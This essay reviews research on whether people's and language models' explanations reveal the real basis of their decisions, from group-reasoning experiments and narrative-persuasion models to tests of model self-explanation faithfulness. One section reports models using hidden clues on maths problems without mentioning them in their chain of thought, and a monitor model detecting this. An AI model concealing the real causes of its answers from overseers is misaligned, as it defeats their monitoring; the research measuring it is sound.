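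Discover's article on the study, *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, points out that those who noticed the switch tended to be better at logic, so some of those who missed it may just not have been paying attention. Inattention does not explain why those who missed it rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. But they may have been judging the answers rather than the arguments, because the switch attributed the right answer to everyone who had been wrong. In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference. Participants in two representative British samples, of 814 and 1,623 people, were more likely to notice inconsistencies in other people's moral judgments than in their own.

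### Large groups and chains of argument

*Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) directly compared exchanging reasons with seeing only other people's answers. In the study, 226 students in 12 groups tried to solve the bat-and-ball puzzle and the marriage puzzle. Students in six groups could talk to their neighbors, while those in the other six could only show each other their answers. The right answer spread rapidly in the groups that talked, even when only 2 of 14 or 3 of 24 students had it at the start. Without discussion, seeing other people's answers improved performance no faster than working alone. Discussion did not help one group in which nobody had the right answer at the start.

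In an online version, the researchers told people how 50 earlier participants had supposedly answered. Nobody who had given the usual wrong answer switched, even when told that 45 of the 50 had chosen the right one. When people also read an argument for each answer, 62 percent switched to the right answer if the majority supported it and 47 percent if the majority opposed it. That difference could be due to chance. In another experiment, the researchers told people the right answer. This persuaded 39 percent without an argument and 78 percent with one.

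Claidière and colleagues also tested whether an argument becomes less persuasive as people pass it on. Each person who changed their mind after reading the argument wrote their own version for the next person, over eight generations. The last versions were as persuasive as the first. People seem to have rebuilt the argument from their own understanding instead of copying it. An argument with steps missing persuaded 26 people, and 18 of them wrote out a complete version. An incomplete rationale can therefore be enough for a reader who can supply the missing steps.

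The chains did so well partly because the researchers passed on only complete and correct arguments. In a separate experiment, a complete argument persuaded half of those who had been wrong, but only a third could also repeat it properly. Claidière and colleagues used a simple model to work out what such rates imply for a large population. Suppose that 10 percent of each generation solve a puzzle unaided, and that everyone else hears one argument from a random member of the previous generation. Let T be the chance that someone who hears the correct argument accepts it and can pass it on. In the long run, the share p of people who have the correct argument satisfies

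p = 0.1 + 0.9Tp, so p = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9T).

If T is one third, p is only 14 percent, and even if T is 90 percent, p is just 53 percent. People do much better if they hear several arguments. With three each, p reaches about half when T is only 50 percent.

### Questions without a demonstrable answer

In all these puzzles, every participant already has the information needed to find the answer. A perfect reasoner of the kind Blackwell's theorem assumes would have worked it out and would learn nothing from the argument. The experiments thus show that reasons can help real people use what they already know, but not that reasons carry private signals from one person to another.

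The puzzles also have answers that one person can prove to another. The psychologists Laughlin and Ellis wrote in 1986 that this requires the people who are wrong to know enough to recognize a correct solution, and the person who is right to have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Groups adopt the correct answer less often when one of these conditions fails. Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave ten-year-olds a problem about a collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The collector gains €20, but many children said €10. Only 8 of the 13 groups with a member who knew the answer adopted it, compared with 14 of 15 on two other problems. The children who were right could do the sums, but may have found it hard to explain why €10 was wrong.

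More confident people can also prevail when they are wrong, even on problems with provable answers. Trouche, Sander and Mercier cite a study by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs of people solved easy mathematics problems. When the more confident partner was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs adopted the wrong answer. In another study they cite, the only person with the right answer sometimes kept it to themselves because they were not very confident.

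Political questions are further from the ideal, because people disagree about the premises. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports three experiments in which prior beliefs affected people's evaluation of political arguments more than the arguments' quality did. Mercier and Sperber can reply that an argument only has to work on someone who accepts its premises, and that it is reasonable to doubt a premise that conflicts with much else one believes. This reply defends the theory, but it means we can learn little about such disputes from the results of logic puzzles. Many practical decisions, including financial choices and numerical estimates, fall between logic puzzles and political questions.

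### Group polarization

When people who already lean the same way discuss a question, they often end up with more extreme opinions, an effect called group polarization. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had residents of two Colorado cities discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups from their own city. The groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal, and those from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. Opinions within the groups also became more uniform.

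Mercier and Sperber think their theory explains this. If everyone agrees, each member can supply arguments for the shared view, and nobody has a motive to criticize those arguments. Mercier and Sperber call such discussions somewhat artificial, since people who agree rarely debate unless an experimenter or institution makes them. They also cite studies in which discussion between people who disagreed brought their opinions closer together.

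People who hear independent evidence for what they already believe should become more confident, so becoming more extreme is not always a mistake. But people who argue for one side leave out their evidence against it. A listener who treats their arguments as a fair sample of the evidence will become too confident, even if every argument is sound. Mercier and Sperber's appeal to artificial settings also helps little, because juries and committees have to discuss questions on which their members already agree.

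### Hidden profiles

The most serious evidence against the view comes from studies in which group members have private information. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Suppose, for example, that candidate A has eight good points and candidate B has four. Everyone learns all four of B's good points, but each person learns only two of A's, and no two people learn the same ones. Each member therefore prefers B, although the group has the information to see that A is better. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

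When every member had all the information, 83 percent of the groups chose the best candidate. When the information was split among members in a hidden profile, so that no one member could see which candidate was best, fewer than a quarter did, even though the members could have told each other what they knew. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members had all the information. They spent much more of their discussion on facts that everyone knew than on unshared ones, but those that brought up more of their unshared facts made better decisions.

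Stasser and Titus later explained part of this with arithmetic. If each person has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to only one member comes up 30 percent of the time, while a fact known to all four comes up 76 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). The argumentative theory suggests another cause. A member who prefers B and argues for it has no reason to mention the two good points they know about A, even though the others need to hear them.

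Mercier and Sperber hold that groups gain from discussion only if their members debate, and that in a typical hidden profile everyone starts by favoring the same wrong candidate. They cite a 2006 study by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, who gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed did better, even when none of them had initially favored the right candidate.

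This defends the theory well, but it leaves a problem for anyone who relies on exchanging reasons to reveal private signals. In an information cascade everyone makes the same choice, so there is no visible disagreement to prompt anyone to ask for reasons. If Dan did ask Carol why she adopted, the theory predicts that she would defend her choice and leave out her own evidence against it, so the cascade would continue.

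## The view that an unfaithful explanation is still evidence

If Carol defended her choice every time, whatever her own evidence, Dan would learn nothing by asking about it. But few people are that consistent. Carol might sometimes admit that her evidence pointed the other way, and even a reason she made up on the spot could be true. On this view, a reason can therefore be good evidence even if it omits or misstates what caused the decision, as long as the listener knows roughly how often such reasons are wrong and in which direction.

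### Rationalization as a useful fiction

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that people who invent reasons for their actions can learn something true from them. Instincts, habits and social norms often lead people to act without weighing beliefs and desires. But evolution, experience and culture have shaped these influences, so the resulting actions tend to suit the world. For example, an infant who crawls to the edge of a drop pulls back by instinct. If the infant then concludes that it pulled back because it knew heights were dangerous, the explanation is false, but the infant has still learned that heights are dangerous. Cushman calls such a conclusion a "useful fiction".

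To get from an action to a belief, a person has to ask which beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible. Cushman describes this as an approximation to Bayes' rule:

P(beliefs, desires | action) ∝ P(action | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires).

The first term on the right is the chance that a rational person with those beliefs and desires would act this way. The second is how plausible those beliefs and desires were to begin with. Someone who recoils from a snake could explain the reaction by citing a belief that snakes bite or a belief that they shoot crossbows. Either belief would make recoiling sensible, but the crossbow belief conflicts with everything else the person knows about animals.

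Cushman's main example of a norm is a taboo in Fiji against eating certain seafood while pregnant or nursing. Most of these foods contain toxins that are especially risky for fetuses and infants. A mother who avoids them only because others do might conclude that they are dangerous, and also keep them away from her baby and from sick people. Habits can also preserve information. People may forget what they ate at a restaurant but still know that they disliked it, and can work out what probably went wrong.

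The argument depends on what caused the action. Someone who wants cookies and knows they are in the kitchen, but walks into the living room by mistake, should not conclude that the cookies are in the living room. Cushman expects people to discount obvious mistakes, such as jumping away from a rubber snake. Carol's case is harder because copying Ann and Bob was not a mistake. But her choice reflects only their evidence, so if she treats it as a further sign that the product is good, she counts that evidence twice.

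The theory is mainly about what people gain from rationalizing their own actions, but an observer can often make the same inference. Cushman notes that a Fijian mother could learn of the danger by asking why her neighbors avoid the food. So if Carol infers her reason only from having adopted the product, Dan learns nothing new from it, because he saw her adopt it and can make the same inference. Her reason helps him only if it also draws on something he cannot see, such as a half-remembered experience with the product. This claim is narrower than Cushman's but plausible, because people usually know more than onlookers about the circumstances of their own decisions.

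### Objections to Cushman's theory

The journal published Cushman's article with commentaries, many of them critical. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer argue that rationalization is rare. Cushman cites an experiment in which researchers tricked people into thinking they had chosen one vacation destination over another, after which they liked it more. Dahl and Waltzer point out that the average rating rose by only 0.08 points on a six-point scale. They also note that, in interviews, most of the Fijian mothers said the forbidden foods could harm their babies. The interviews don't show whether the mothers believed this before they followed the taboo or only afterwards. But if Dahl and Waltzer are right that most stated reasons are real ones, listeners have more reason to trust the explanations they hear.

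Other critics accept that rationalization is common but doubt that it leads toward the truth. Jake Quilty-Dunn thinks it mainly protects people's good opinion of themselves. He cites a study in which people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to attribute emotions to cows than people who had eaten cashews, though neither snack was evidence about cows. Jason D'Cruz calls the claim that rationalization helps on average an empirical conjecture, and would distinguish rationalization that extracts information from the kind that starts from wishful thinking.

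Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that people choose reasons their audience will accept. In one study they cite, having to justify a choice made people in Hong Kong more likely to pick a compromise option and people in the United States less likely to. Someone who hears such a justification may learn more about local opinion than about the options.

Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, who ran the choice-blindness experiments, and their co-author Philip Pärnamets raise a different problem. Some participants gave reasons for a choice they had never made and later went back to their original preference. The researchers ask whether these participants were the ones who made the best use of the information in their first choice. Cushman's argument gives a listener no grounds for trusting reasons for a choice the speaker did not make.

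In the commentary most relevant to listeners, Neil Levy suggests that people rationalize partly to make their behavior predictable to others and to let others examine the beliefs behind it. Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel reply, in effect, that rationalization often prevents this examination. In their example, a cashier gives Dana $20 in change instead of $1, and she keeps it, telling herself that he once sold her a damp newspaper. If someone shows that this is a bad reason, she will look for another, because her real motive is the money. A friend who hears her excuse learns that the newsstand sold a damp newspaper, so the excuse carries some information about the world. But Dana picked that fact because it suited her, so the friend has to allow for facts she left out.

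### What a partly faithful rationale is worth

An example shows how much a reader should discount a rationale that may be unfaithful. Suppose that everyone in a cascade chooses A whatever their own signal, and that each signal is right 70 percent of the time. Half the time, people report their true signal in their rationale. Otherwise, they report a signal for A to match their choice. The reader knows all this but cannot tell which kind of rationale they are reading.

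People whose signal favors A say "A" whether or not they rationalize, so only people with a contrary signal misreport it. If A is better, 70 percent of people have a signal for A, and half of the other 30 percent also say "A", for a total of 85 percent. If B is better, the total is 30 percent plus half of 70 percent, or 65 percent. Hearing "A" therefore multiplies the odds in favor of A by the likelihood ratio, which is 0.85/0.65, or about 1.3. If rationales were always faithful, the ratio would be 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. For the choice alone it is 1, because everyone chooses A regardless of their signal.

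Rationalization does not weaken a stated "B" as evidence. Nobody in this example invents a reason against their own choice, so anyone who says "B" is telling the truth, and the odds shift toward B by a factor of 2.3.

Bob's adoption in the original cascade was also worth 1.3, for the same reason. When his signal disagreed with Ann's, he tossed a coin, so his choice hid half of his contrary signals.

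In general, if a share f of rationales is faithful and signals have accuracy p, the likelihood ratio of a stated "A" is

[1 − f(1 − p)] / (1 − fp).

The table gives the results for p = 0.7, starting from even odds and assuming that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's.

| Share of rationales that are faithful | Odds for A after one "A" | Odds for A after five "A"s |
|---|---|---|
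| 0 percent | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 25 percent | 1.1 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 50 percent | 1.3 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |
| 75 percent | 1.6 to 1 | 11.6 to 1 |
| 90 percent | 2.0 to 1 | 30 to 1 |
| 100 percent | 2.3 to 1 | 69 to 1 |

When half the rationales are faithful, five people who all say "A" justify odds of about 3.8 to 1 that A is better, or 79 percent. A reader who assumes every rationale is faithful reaches 69 to 1, or nearly 99 percent. If A is worth choosing only when it is at least 90 percent likely to be better, this trusting reader chooses A when a careful reader would not, and is wrong about one time in five. Even when 90 percent of the rationales are faithful, the trusting reader's odds are more than twice what they should be.

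The two readers can also reach opposite conclusions. Suppose three people say "A" and two say "B". The trusting reader counts a majority of one for A and puts the odds at 2.3 to 1 in favor of A. The careful reader gives more weight to the two who spoke against their own choice and puts the odds at 2.4 to 1 in favor of B.

Dan can benefit from Carol's rationale even if it is faithful only half the time. After seeing Ann, Bob and Carol adopt, he would adopt regardless of his own signal and be right 75 percent of the time. If Carol also gives her reason, she admits to contrary evidence about one time in five. Dan then rejects if his own signal is negative too, which raises his chance of being right to 78 percent. A fully faithful rationale would raise it to 81 percent. In this case he would do just as well if he trusted her completely, because a stated "A" only supports the choice he would have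 made anyway. Complete trust becomes harmful when he adds up many such reasons or faces a decision that calls for high confidence.

The calculation changes if the speakers share the same habits. Suppose it is equally likely that all five are always honest or that all five always say whatever fits their choice. One "A" still gives odds of 1.3 to 1 for A. But five "A"s now give odds of only about 1.2 to 1, less than a single "A", because unanimity suggests that the group never admits to contrary evidence. If four say "A" and one says "B", the group must be honest, and the odds for A rise to 12.7 to 1. Five explanations by the same language model may be similar, since whatever makes one of them unfaithful could affect the others.

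### Measuring what an explanation adds

Information theory offers a direct measure of what a rationale reveals about the speaker's evidence. Let s be the private signal, a the action and r the rationale, and let H stand for the average remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The information about the signal given the action is

I(s; r | a) = H(s | a) − H(s | a, r).

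Suppose A and B are equally likely to be better in the cascade example. The action then leaves one bit of uncertainty about the signal, and a faithful rationale removes all of it. A rationale that is faithful half the time removes only 0.31 bits, because when the stated signal is A, there is still a one in three chance that the actual signal was B. Since the signal itself is often wrong, even a faithful rationale gives only 0.12 bits about which option is better, and one that is faithful half the time gives 0.04.

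Nobody can calculate these figures for a real person or language model without knowing their private signal. Researchers therefore turn to something they can observe, the simulatability gain in predicting a model's other answers. A predictor who is already right 90 percent of the time can gain at most ten points, so *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* divides the gain by the largest possible one:

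normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, the normalized gain is 30 percent, because they eliminate a net 30 percent of the errors. A gain of zero means the explanations do not help, and a negative gain means they mislead.

### How well language models explain themselves

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. It turned records from seven datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon quit, or whether a self-driving car should swerve. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a counterfactual, a question about a similar case. Earlier studies often created counterfactuals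 by inserting random words or changing one detail, but this study used 7,000 pairs of real records that differed in at most two features.

Explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which is a normalized gain of 11 to 37 percent. Larger Qwen models explained themselves better than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models. The subject of the questions mattered more than model size, with an average gain of 42.8 percent on questions about diabetes and 6 percent on moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations did not help or were misleading.

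Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, which limits how well any explanation can predict them. The researchers estimated the highest possible gain for two models by asking them each question many times. The estimate was 78 percent for Qwen3-32B, whose actual gain was 36 percent, and 91 percent for Gemma 3 27B, whose actual gain was 35 percent. Most of the shortfall from 100 percent therefore had other causes.

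An explanation might help only because it is a sensible argument that any competent model could have written for the answer. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the average normalized gain for the top three models in each family.

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
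|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 percent | 31.2 percent |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 percent | 33.2 percent |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 percent | 31.7 percent |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 percent | 28.0 percent |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 percent | 30.2 percent |

Models' own explanations were better than another model's in every family, even when the other model was stronger. The Gemma models do not write out their reasoning before answering, so their advantage cannot come from access to written reasoning. This is evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. But the advantage is small, since outside explanations provided about nine tenths of the gain. Nisbett and Wilson claimed that an observer could explain a person's choice as well as the person could, and this is nearly right for these models.

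The researchers also counted "highly misleading" explanations, after which all five predictors were wrong. The rate was about 15 percent for the smallest Qwen model and between 5 and 9 percent for the leading ones. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. On questions about income, however, explanations were more misleading when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. This suggests that the explanations described the models' use of relevant facts poorly and did not mainly hide social bias.

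Training may strengthen the link between a model's explanations and its behavior. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to say whether their answer would change without some cue, such as a hint or a statement of the user's role. The training examples described the original model's behavior, and a second part of the training kept the model's behavior close to the original, though it still shifted somewhat. Where the old and new behavior differed, the explanations matched the new behavior 79, 82 and 63 percent of the time on three tasks, although the training examples described only the old behavior. Without the second part of the training, the effect reversed. A model that had only learned to imitate its training examples would have described the old behavior with or without that second part.

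### Human readers

The predictors in these tests were language models, and people may gain much less from explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants saw the model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, which could easily be due to chance in such a small study. Despite this small improvement, their average confidence rose substantially, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though some of that increase may have come from seeing each question a second time.

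Language models doing the same task gained much more, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched people's only about 60 percent of the time, so it was a poor substitute for a human reader.

Explanations helped people most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the next question. Hong and Roth described others as "persuasive but not diagnostic". One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous. Such details led some people to abandon a correct prediction.

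For the language models, explanations written after the answer were about as useful as chains of thought written before it. If this holds more widely, a reason can be informative about a decision without having helped produce it.

### Evidence in what an explanation leaves out

A reader who knows what to look for can also learn from an explanation that conceals the cause. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gave three models clues to mathematics problems that were too hard for them, so a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. METR then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue, and asked it whether the first model had really solved the problem.

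The o3 model recognized 99.3 percent of the cases in which a model had used a clue, and correctly cleared 96.2 percent of those in which there was none. It did about as well on the simplest clues, which models often failed to mention. A hypothetical example from METR shows how this is possible. A model tries and fails to solve a problem, then announces that divine inspiration has told it the answer is 23. The explanation is false, but it makes clear that the model did not work out the answer.

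The test may have been easier than it looks. The model could at least sometimes solve the problems that had no clues, so o3's judgments may have partly reflected how hard each problem was. o3 also had information about what kind of cheating to look for, while a reader of an ordinary explanation may not know which influence to suspect.

### Learning about the speaker and learning about the world

The most serious objection is that this evidence concerns what an explanation reveals about the model, while a later decision-maker, like the doctor's colleague, usually needs to know about the world.

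In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the predictors saw the same patient record as the model, so the model had no private information to pass on. Its explanation could help them predict its answers just as well even if the model was completely wrong about heart disease. A model that followed one crude rule and stated it would be among the easiest to predict.

The same formula could measure information about the world if the predictor had to guess the fact instead of the model's next answer. Dan's accuracy rose from 75 to 78 percent when Carol's rationale was faithful half the time, a normalized gain of 11 percent. A fully faithful rationale would raise the gain to 22 percent. These figures happen to be in the same range as those for the language models, but they measure a different kind of gain, and a high score on one does not guarantee a high score on the other.

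Still, knowing how someone decides can help others judge how strong the decision is as evidence. Suppose that half the doctors in a hospital prescribe a drug only when a test indicates it, and that the test is right 70 percent of the time. The other half prescribe it to everyone. A colleague who sees a prescription but not the test result should multiply the odds that the patient needs the drug by 1.3, by the same arithmetic as before. If the doctor's explanation reveals which kind of doctor wrote the prescription, the multiplier becomes 2.3 for a doctor who follows the test and 1 for a doctor who prescribes the drug to everyone.

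This works only if the two kinds of doctor give different explanations. If those who prescribe the drug to everyone also cite the test, the prescription is still worth 1.3, but a colleague who believes the explanation will treat it as worth 2.3.

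## The view that explanations persuade without informing

In the hospital example, the doctor may know a test result that the colleague does not. But often the person giving reasons has no private information. A broker and a client can look at the same record of returns, and a pundit and a voter at the same election results. The broker's explanation then adds no evidence, but it can still change what the client believes. Economists who study narratives have built the strongest case for the third view on situations like this. They ask how people interpret facts that everyone can see, rather than which facts a speaker chooses to report.

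### Stories fitted after the fact

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, describe a listener who sees some data and hears an interpretation of it. The listener compares this with their own interpretation, adopts whichever made the data more likely, and then revises their beliefs as if it were true. If h is the data, m an interpretation and ω a possible state of the world, the fit of the interpretation is

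Pr(h | m) = sum over ω of Pr(h | ω, m) × Pr(ω).

Here is a shortened version of their main example. An investment fund failed to beat the market for two years and then succeeded for two years. Suppose its chance of success is the same every year, and before seeing the record an investor considers every success rate θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability of this exact record is then ∫θ²(1 − θ)² dθ = 1/30, and the chance of success next year is 1/2.

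A broker who wants to sell the fund says that the market changed after the second year, so only the last two years matter. If the success rates before and after the change are independent, the record has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the chance of success next year is 3/4. The broker could also have chosen a different date for the change.

| Interpretation | Probability of the record | Chance of success next year |
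|---|---|---|
| No change | 1/30 | 50 percent |
| Change after year one | 1/24 | 60 percent |
| Change after year two | 1/9 | 75 percent |
| Change after year three | 1/24 | 67 percent |

All three false stories fit the record better than the truth does, and the one that fits best also gives the highest forecast, so the investor believes the broker.

An investor can reasonably consider that something may have changed. Suppose that before seeing the record, the investor thought there was a 50 percent chance of no change and divided the rest equally among the three dates. The investor would now forecast 63 percent. The forecast rises to 75 percent if the investor mistakenly treats the best-fitting date as if the broker had proposed it before the results came in. Brokers will often have the opportunity to tell such a story, because even if the success rate never changes, a third of all four-year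 records allow one that fits better than the truth and also raises the forecast.

The investor would be better off hearing the recommendation without the explanation. If the broker recommends every fund, the recommendation alone is no evidence, and the investor's forecast stays at 50 percent. If the fund is worth buying only when the forecast is above 60 percent, the investor buys it only because of the explanation.

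### What limits the persuader

A persuader cannot make people believe just anything. In another of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, an investor thinks that 20 percent of funds are good, and that in a given year 75 percent of good funds and 25 percent of bad ones have high returns. After a fund has a year of high returns, the investor puts the chance that it is good at 43 percent. The investor would reject a broker's claim that only good funds ever have high returns, because it would make high returns at most 20 percent likely, compared with 35 percent under the investor's own interpretation. The broker does best by saying that all good funds and about one in five bad funds have high returns, which raises the investor's estimate to 57 percent.

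In general, a persuader can raise the probability of a state to at most its prior probability divided by the fit of the listener's own interpretation, which here is 0.20/0.35, or about 0.57. People who find the data surprising are therefore the easiest to persuade. Interpretations that fit the data very well do not move beliefs far, because they imply that the data were unsurprising.

In this theory, explanations can also help listeners. A patient who cannot read a test result and would otherwise ignore it may be better off with a doctor's slanted interpretation than with none. The harm is clearest when the listener would have interpreted the data correctly without help.

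The theory assumes that listeners do not think of new interpretations, do not discount a message for the speaker's motives, and do not allow for the speaker's freedom to choose a story after seeing the data. Blackwell's guarantee that extra information cannot hurt does not cover such listeners, because they misjudge how the message was chosen. Schwartzstein and Sunderam say that their main results still hold if listeners demand a better fit from biased speakers, or average several interpretations instead of choosing one.

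### Sharing interpretations in groups

*Shared Models in Networks, Organizations, and Groups* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2022) applies the same rule to people who have nothing to gain by persuading others. Everyone has the same prior beliefs and sees the same public data. Some people keep the standard interpretation, which is usually the true one, and others think of an alternative that fits the data better. Everyone then hears the interpretations of the people in their network and adopts the one that fits best.

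In their main example, right-leaning voters think before an election that either candidate is equally likely to win, but that a left-leaning winner would have a 75 percent chance of having won unfairly. The left-leaning candidate wins and officials find no evidence of fraud. In the example, this proves that the election was fair, and some voters realize this at first. But a fair victory for the left had a prior probability of only 12.5 percent. Other voters suggest that the system is rigged so that evidence of fraud never appears when the left wins, which would give the outcome a probability of 50 percent. Because this interpretation fits four times as well, everyone adopts it. The voters end up believing there is a 25 percent chance the election was fair, just as they would have said of a left-leaning victory before the vote.

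Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that the best possible fit of any interpretation leading to a given belief is

fit = 1 / (the largest factor by which the belief raises the probability of any state).

An interpretation that leaves every probability unchanged has a factor of 1, so it can fit the data perfectly. In effect, it treats whatever happened as bound to happen. If everyone hears everyone else, the group adopts this interpretation and its members return to their prior beliefs, feeling that they understand the data completely.

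People return completely to the prior only if they are willing to consider every possible interpretation and the group is large enough that somebody thinks of each one. If people talk only to those who had a similar first reaction, each group moves to the first reaction among its members that was closest to the prior. For example, suppose everyone's prior is 50 percent, and those whose first reaction was 75 percent or more talk only to each other. They will all end up at 75 percent. Groups can therefore go on disagreeing even if their members hear a few of the other side's arguments, because the members have already found arguments that fit better.

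When people consider only a few kinds of interpretation, sharing those interpretations can move beliefs away from the prior. In one example, venture capitalists explain the success of past startups by either profits or the management team's experience. The optimists settle on experience, which fits better, and become more optimistic.

As evidence, Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that optimistic investors on the social network StockTwits became less optimistic after a company announced disappointing earnings, but their optimism soon recovered. This fits the theory, but it would also happen if people lost interest in the news. The theory is consistent with findings that discussion makes groups more uniform and more confident, but it does not explain why like-minded groups often become more extreme, as the discussion groups in Colorado did.

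In *Discussion of "Sharing Models to Interpret Data"* (2024), Ederer objects that sharing interpretations seems to make matters strictly worse in this theory, since people who hear more of them learn less from the data. He also finds it unrealistic that each person evaluates thousands of interpretations. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's results are about data that are open to interpretation, as in the election example, where nobody disputes who received more votes, only whether the vote was fair. The experiments in which discussion spread the right answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle seem to conflict with Ederer's first objection, but anyone can check the answer to that puzzle.

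### Competing causal stories

The fund's broker misled the investor about when the success rate changed. A story can also mislead people about what causes what, even if every fact in it is correct. *A Model of Competing Narratives* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2018) represents such stories as causal diagrams, with arrows from causes to effects.

In their example, a country chooses a hawkish or dovish policy toward a hostile regime and hopes that the regime will fall. The policy actually makes no difference, and the regime falls half the time. Nationalism in the rival country is strong only when the policy is hawkish and the regime survives. If the two policies have been equally common, the historical record consists of these four cases in equal numbers:

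| Policy | Regime | Nationalism |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | Falls | Weak |
| Hawkish | Survives | Strong |
| Dovish | Falls | Weak |
| Dovish | Survives | Weak |

The doves' diagram is policy → nationalism → regime. They argue that a dovish policy keeps nationalism weak and that regimes fall when nationalism is weak. Nationalism is always weak under a dovish policy, and regimes fall in two of the three cases with weak nationalism. The doves therefore expect their policy to succeed 67 percent of the time. They expect a hawkish policy to succeed only 33 percent of the time, because nationalism is weak under it only half the time.

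The hawks' diagram is policy → regime ← nationalism. They treat nationalism as an outside condition and argue that a tough policy can exploit it when it is weak. Nationalism is weak in three of the four cases, and the regime falls whenever a tough policy meets weak nationalism. The hawks therefore expect a tough policy to succeed 75 percent of the time and a soft one 37.5 percent of the time. They overlook that their policy affects how often nationalism is weak.

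Both sides could discover their mistake by comparing the hawkish rows with the dovish ones, since the regime falls in half of each. But in the theory, people look only at the correlations that a story draws to their attention. They choose the story and policy that together give them the most hope, after allowing for how far the policy is from the one they would otherwise prefer. Eliaz and Spiegler find this plausible for politics because one person has almost no influence on policy and so loses almost nothing by being wrong.

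The opposing stories coexist because each becomes less attractive as its policy becomes more common. If α is the share of the time that policy has been hawkish, the hawks expect their policy to succeed with probability (2 − α)/2, and the doves expect theirs to succeed with probability 1/(2 − α). As hawkish policies become more frequent, the first probability falls and the second rises, so some people switch to the doves' story. The two stories are equally attractive when α is 2 − √2, or about 59 percent. Each side then expects its own policy to succeed 71 percent of the time and the other side's 35 percent.

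Someone who listened carefully to both sides could notice that the facts each side uses refute the other's diagram. Eliaz and Spiegler suggest that this person might become more scientific, but might equally well conclude that all stories are wrong and keep the most hopeful one. Their later paper, *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)* (2026), shows that news media that want to engage their audiences can polarize them with false narratives without passing on any information.

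This theory differs from Schwartzstein and Sunderam's on why people believe a story. In their account, right-leaning voters accept that the election was rigged because this makes the result less surprising, even though the idea offers little hope.

### Whether more data corrects the error

More cases would not correct the doves' mistake. If they had four million cases instead of four, in the same proportions, they would arrive at the same 67 and 33 percent and be more certain of them. Economists call this misspecified learning, which means learning from data while considering only false explanations. As data accumulate, such a learner typically settles on whichever of these false explanations comes closest to the observed frequencies.

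The learner may still notice that something is wrong. When the two policies are equally common, the hawks' diagram implies that regimes fall about 56 percent of the time overall, when the actual figure is 50 percent. The doves' diagram gives the correct overall figure, so checking the average would not reveal its error. Eliaz and Spiegler show that even if people reject every story that gets the average wrong, they will still divide between two opposing policies if enough different stories are available.

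A long record does not protect the fund's investor either. Suppose a century of results shows that the fund succeeds in half of all years. Two successes in a row then have a probability of 1/4. Under a broker's story that everything changed two years ago and the new success rate could be anything, the probability is 1/3. This story fits the two successes better and raises the forecast chance of success from 50 to 75 percent, and the broker can use it whenever the last two years were good. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that a longer history can even help the persuader, because it offers more dates when something might have changed. Data that have only one interpretation do limit persuasion.

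### Experiments with biased advisers

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested this theory with participants who played investors and financial advisers. Both saw ten years of successes and failures of an imaginary company that had changed its chief executive once. The investor had to estimate the chance of success under the current executive. The adviser sent a story made up of three numbers: the year of the change and the chance of success before and after it. Some advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, some if it was low, and some if it was accurate. Investors did not know which of these incentives their adviser had.

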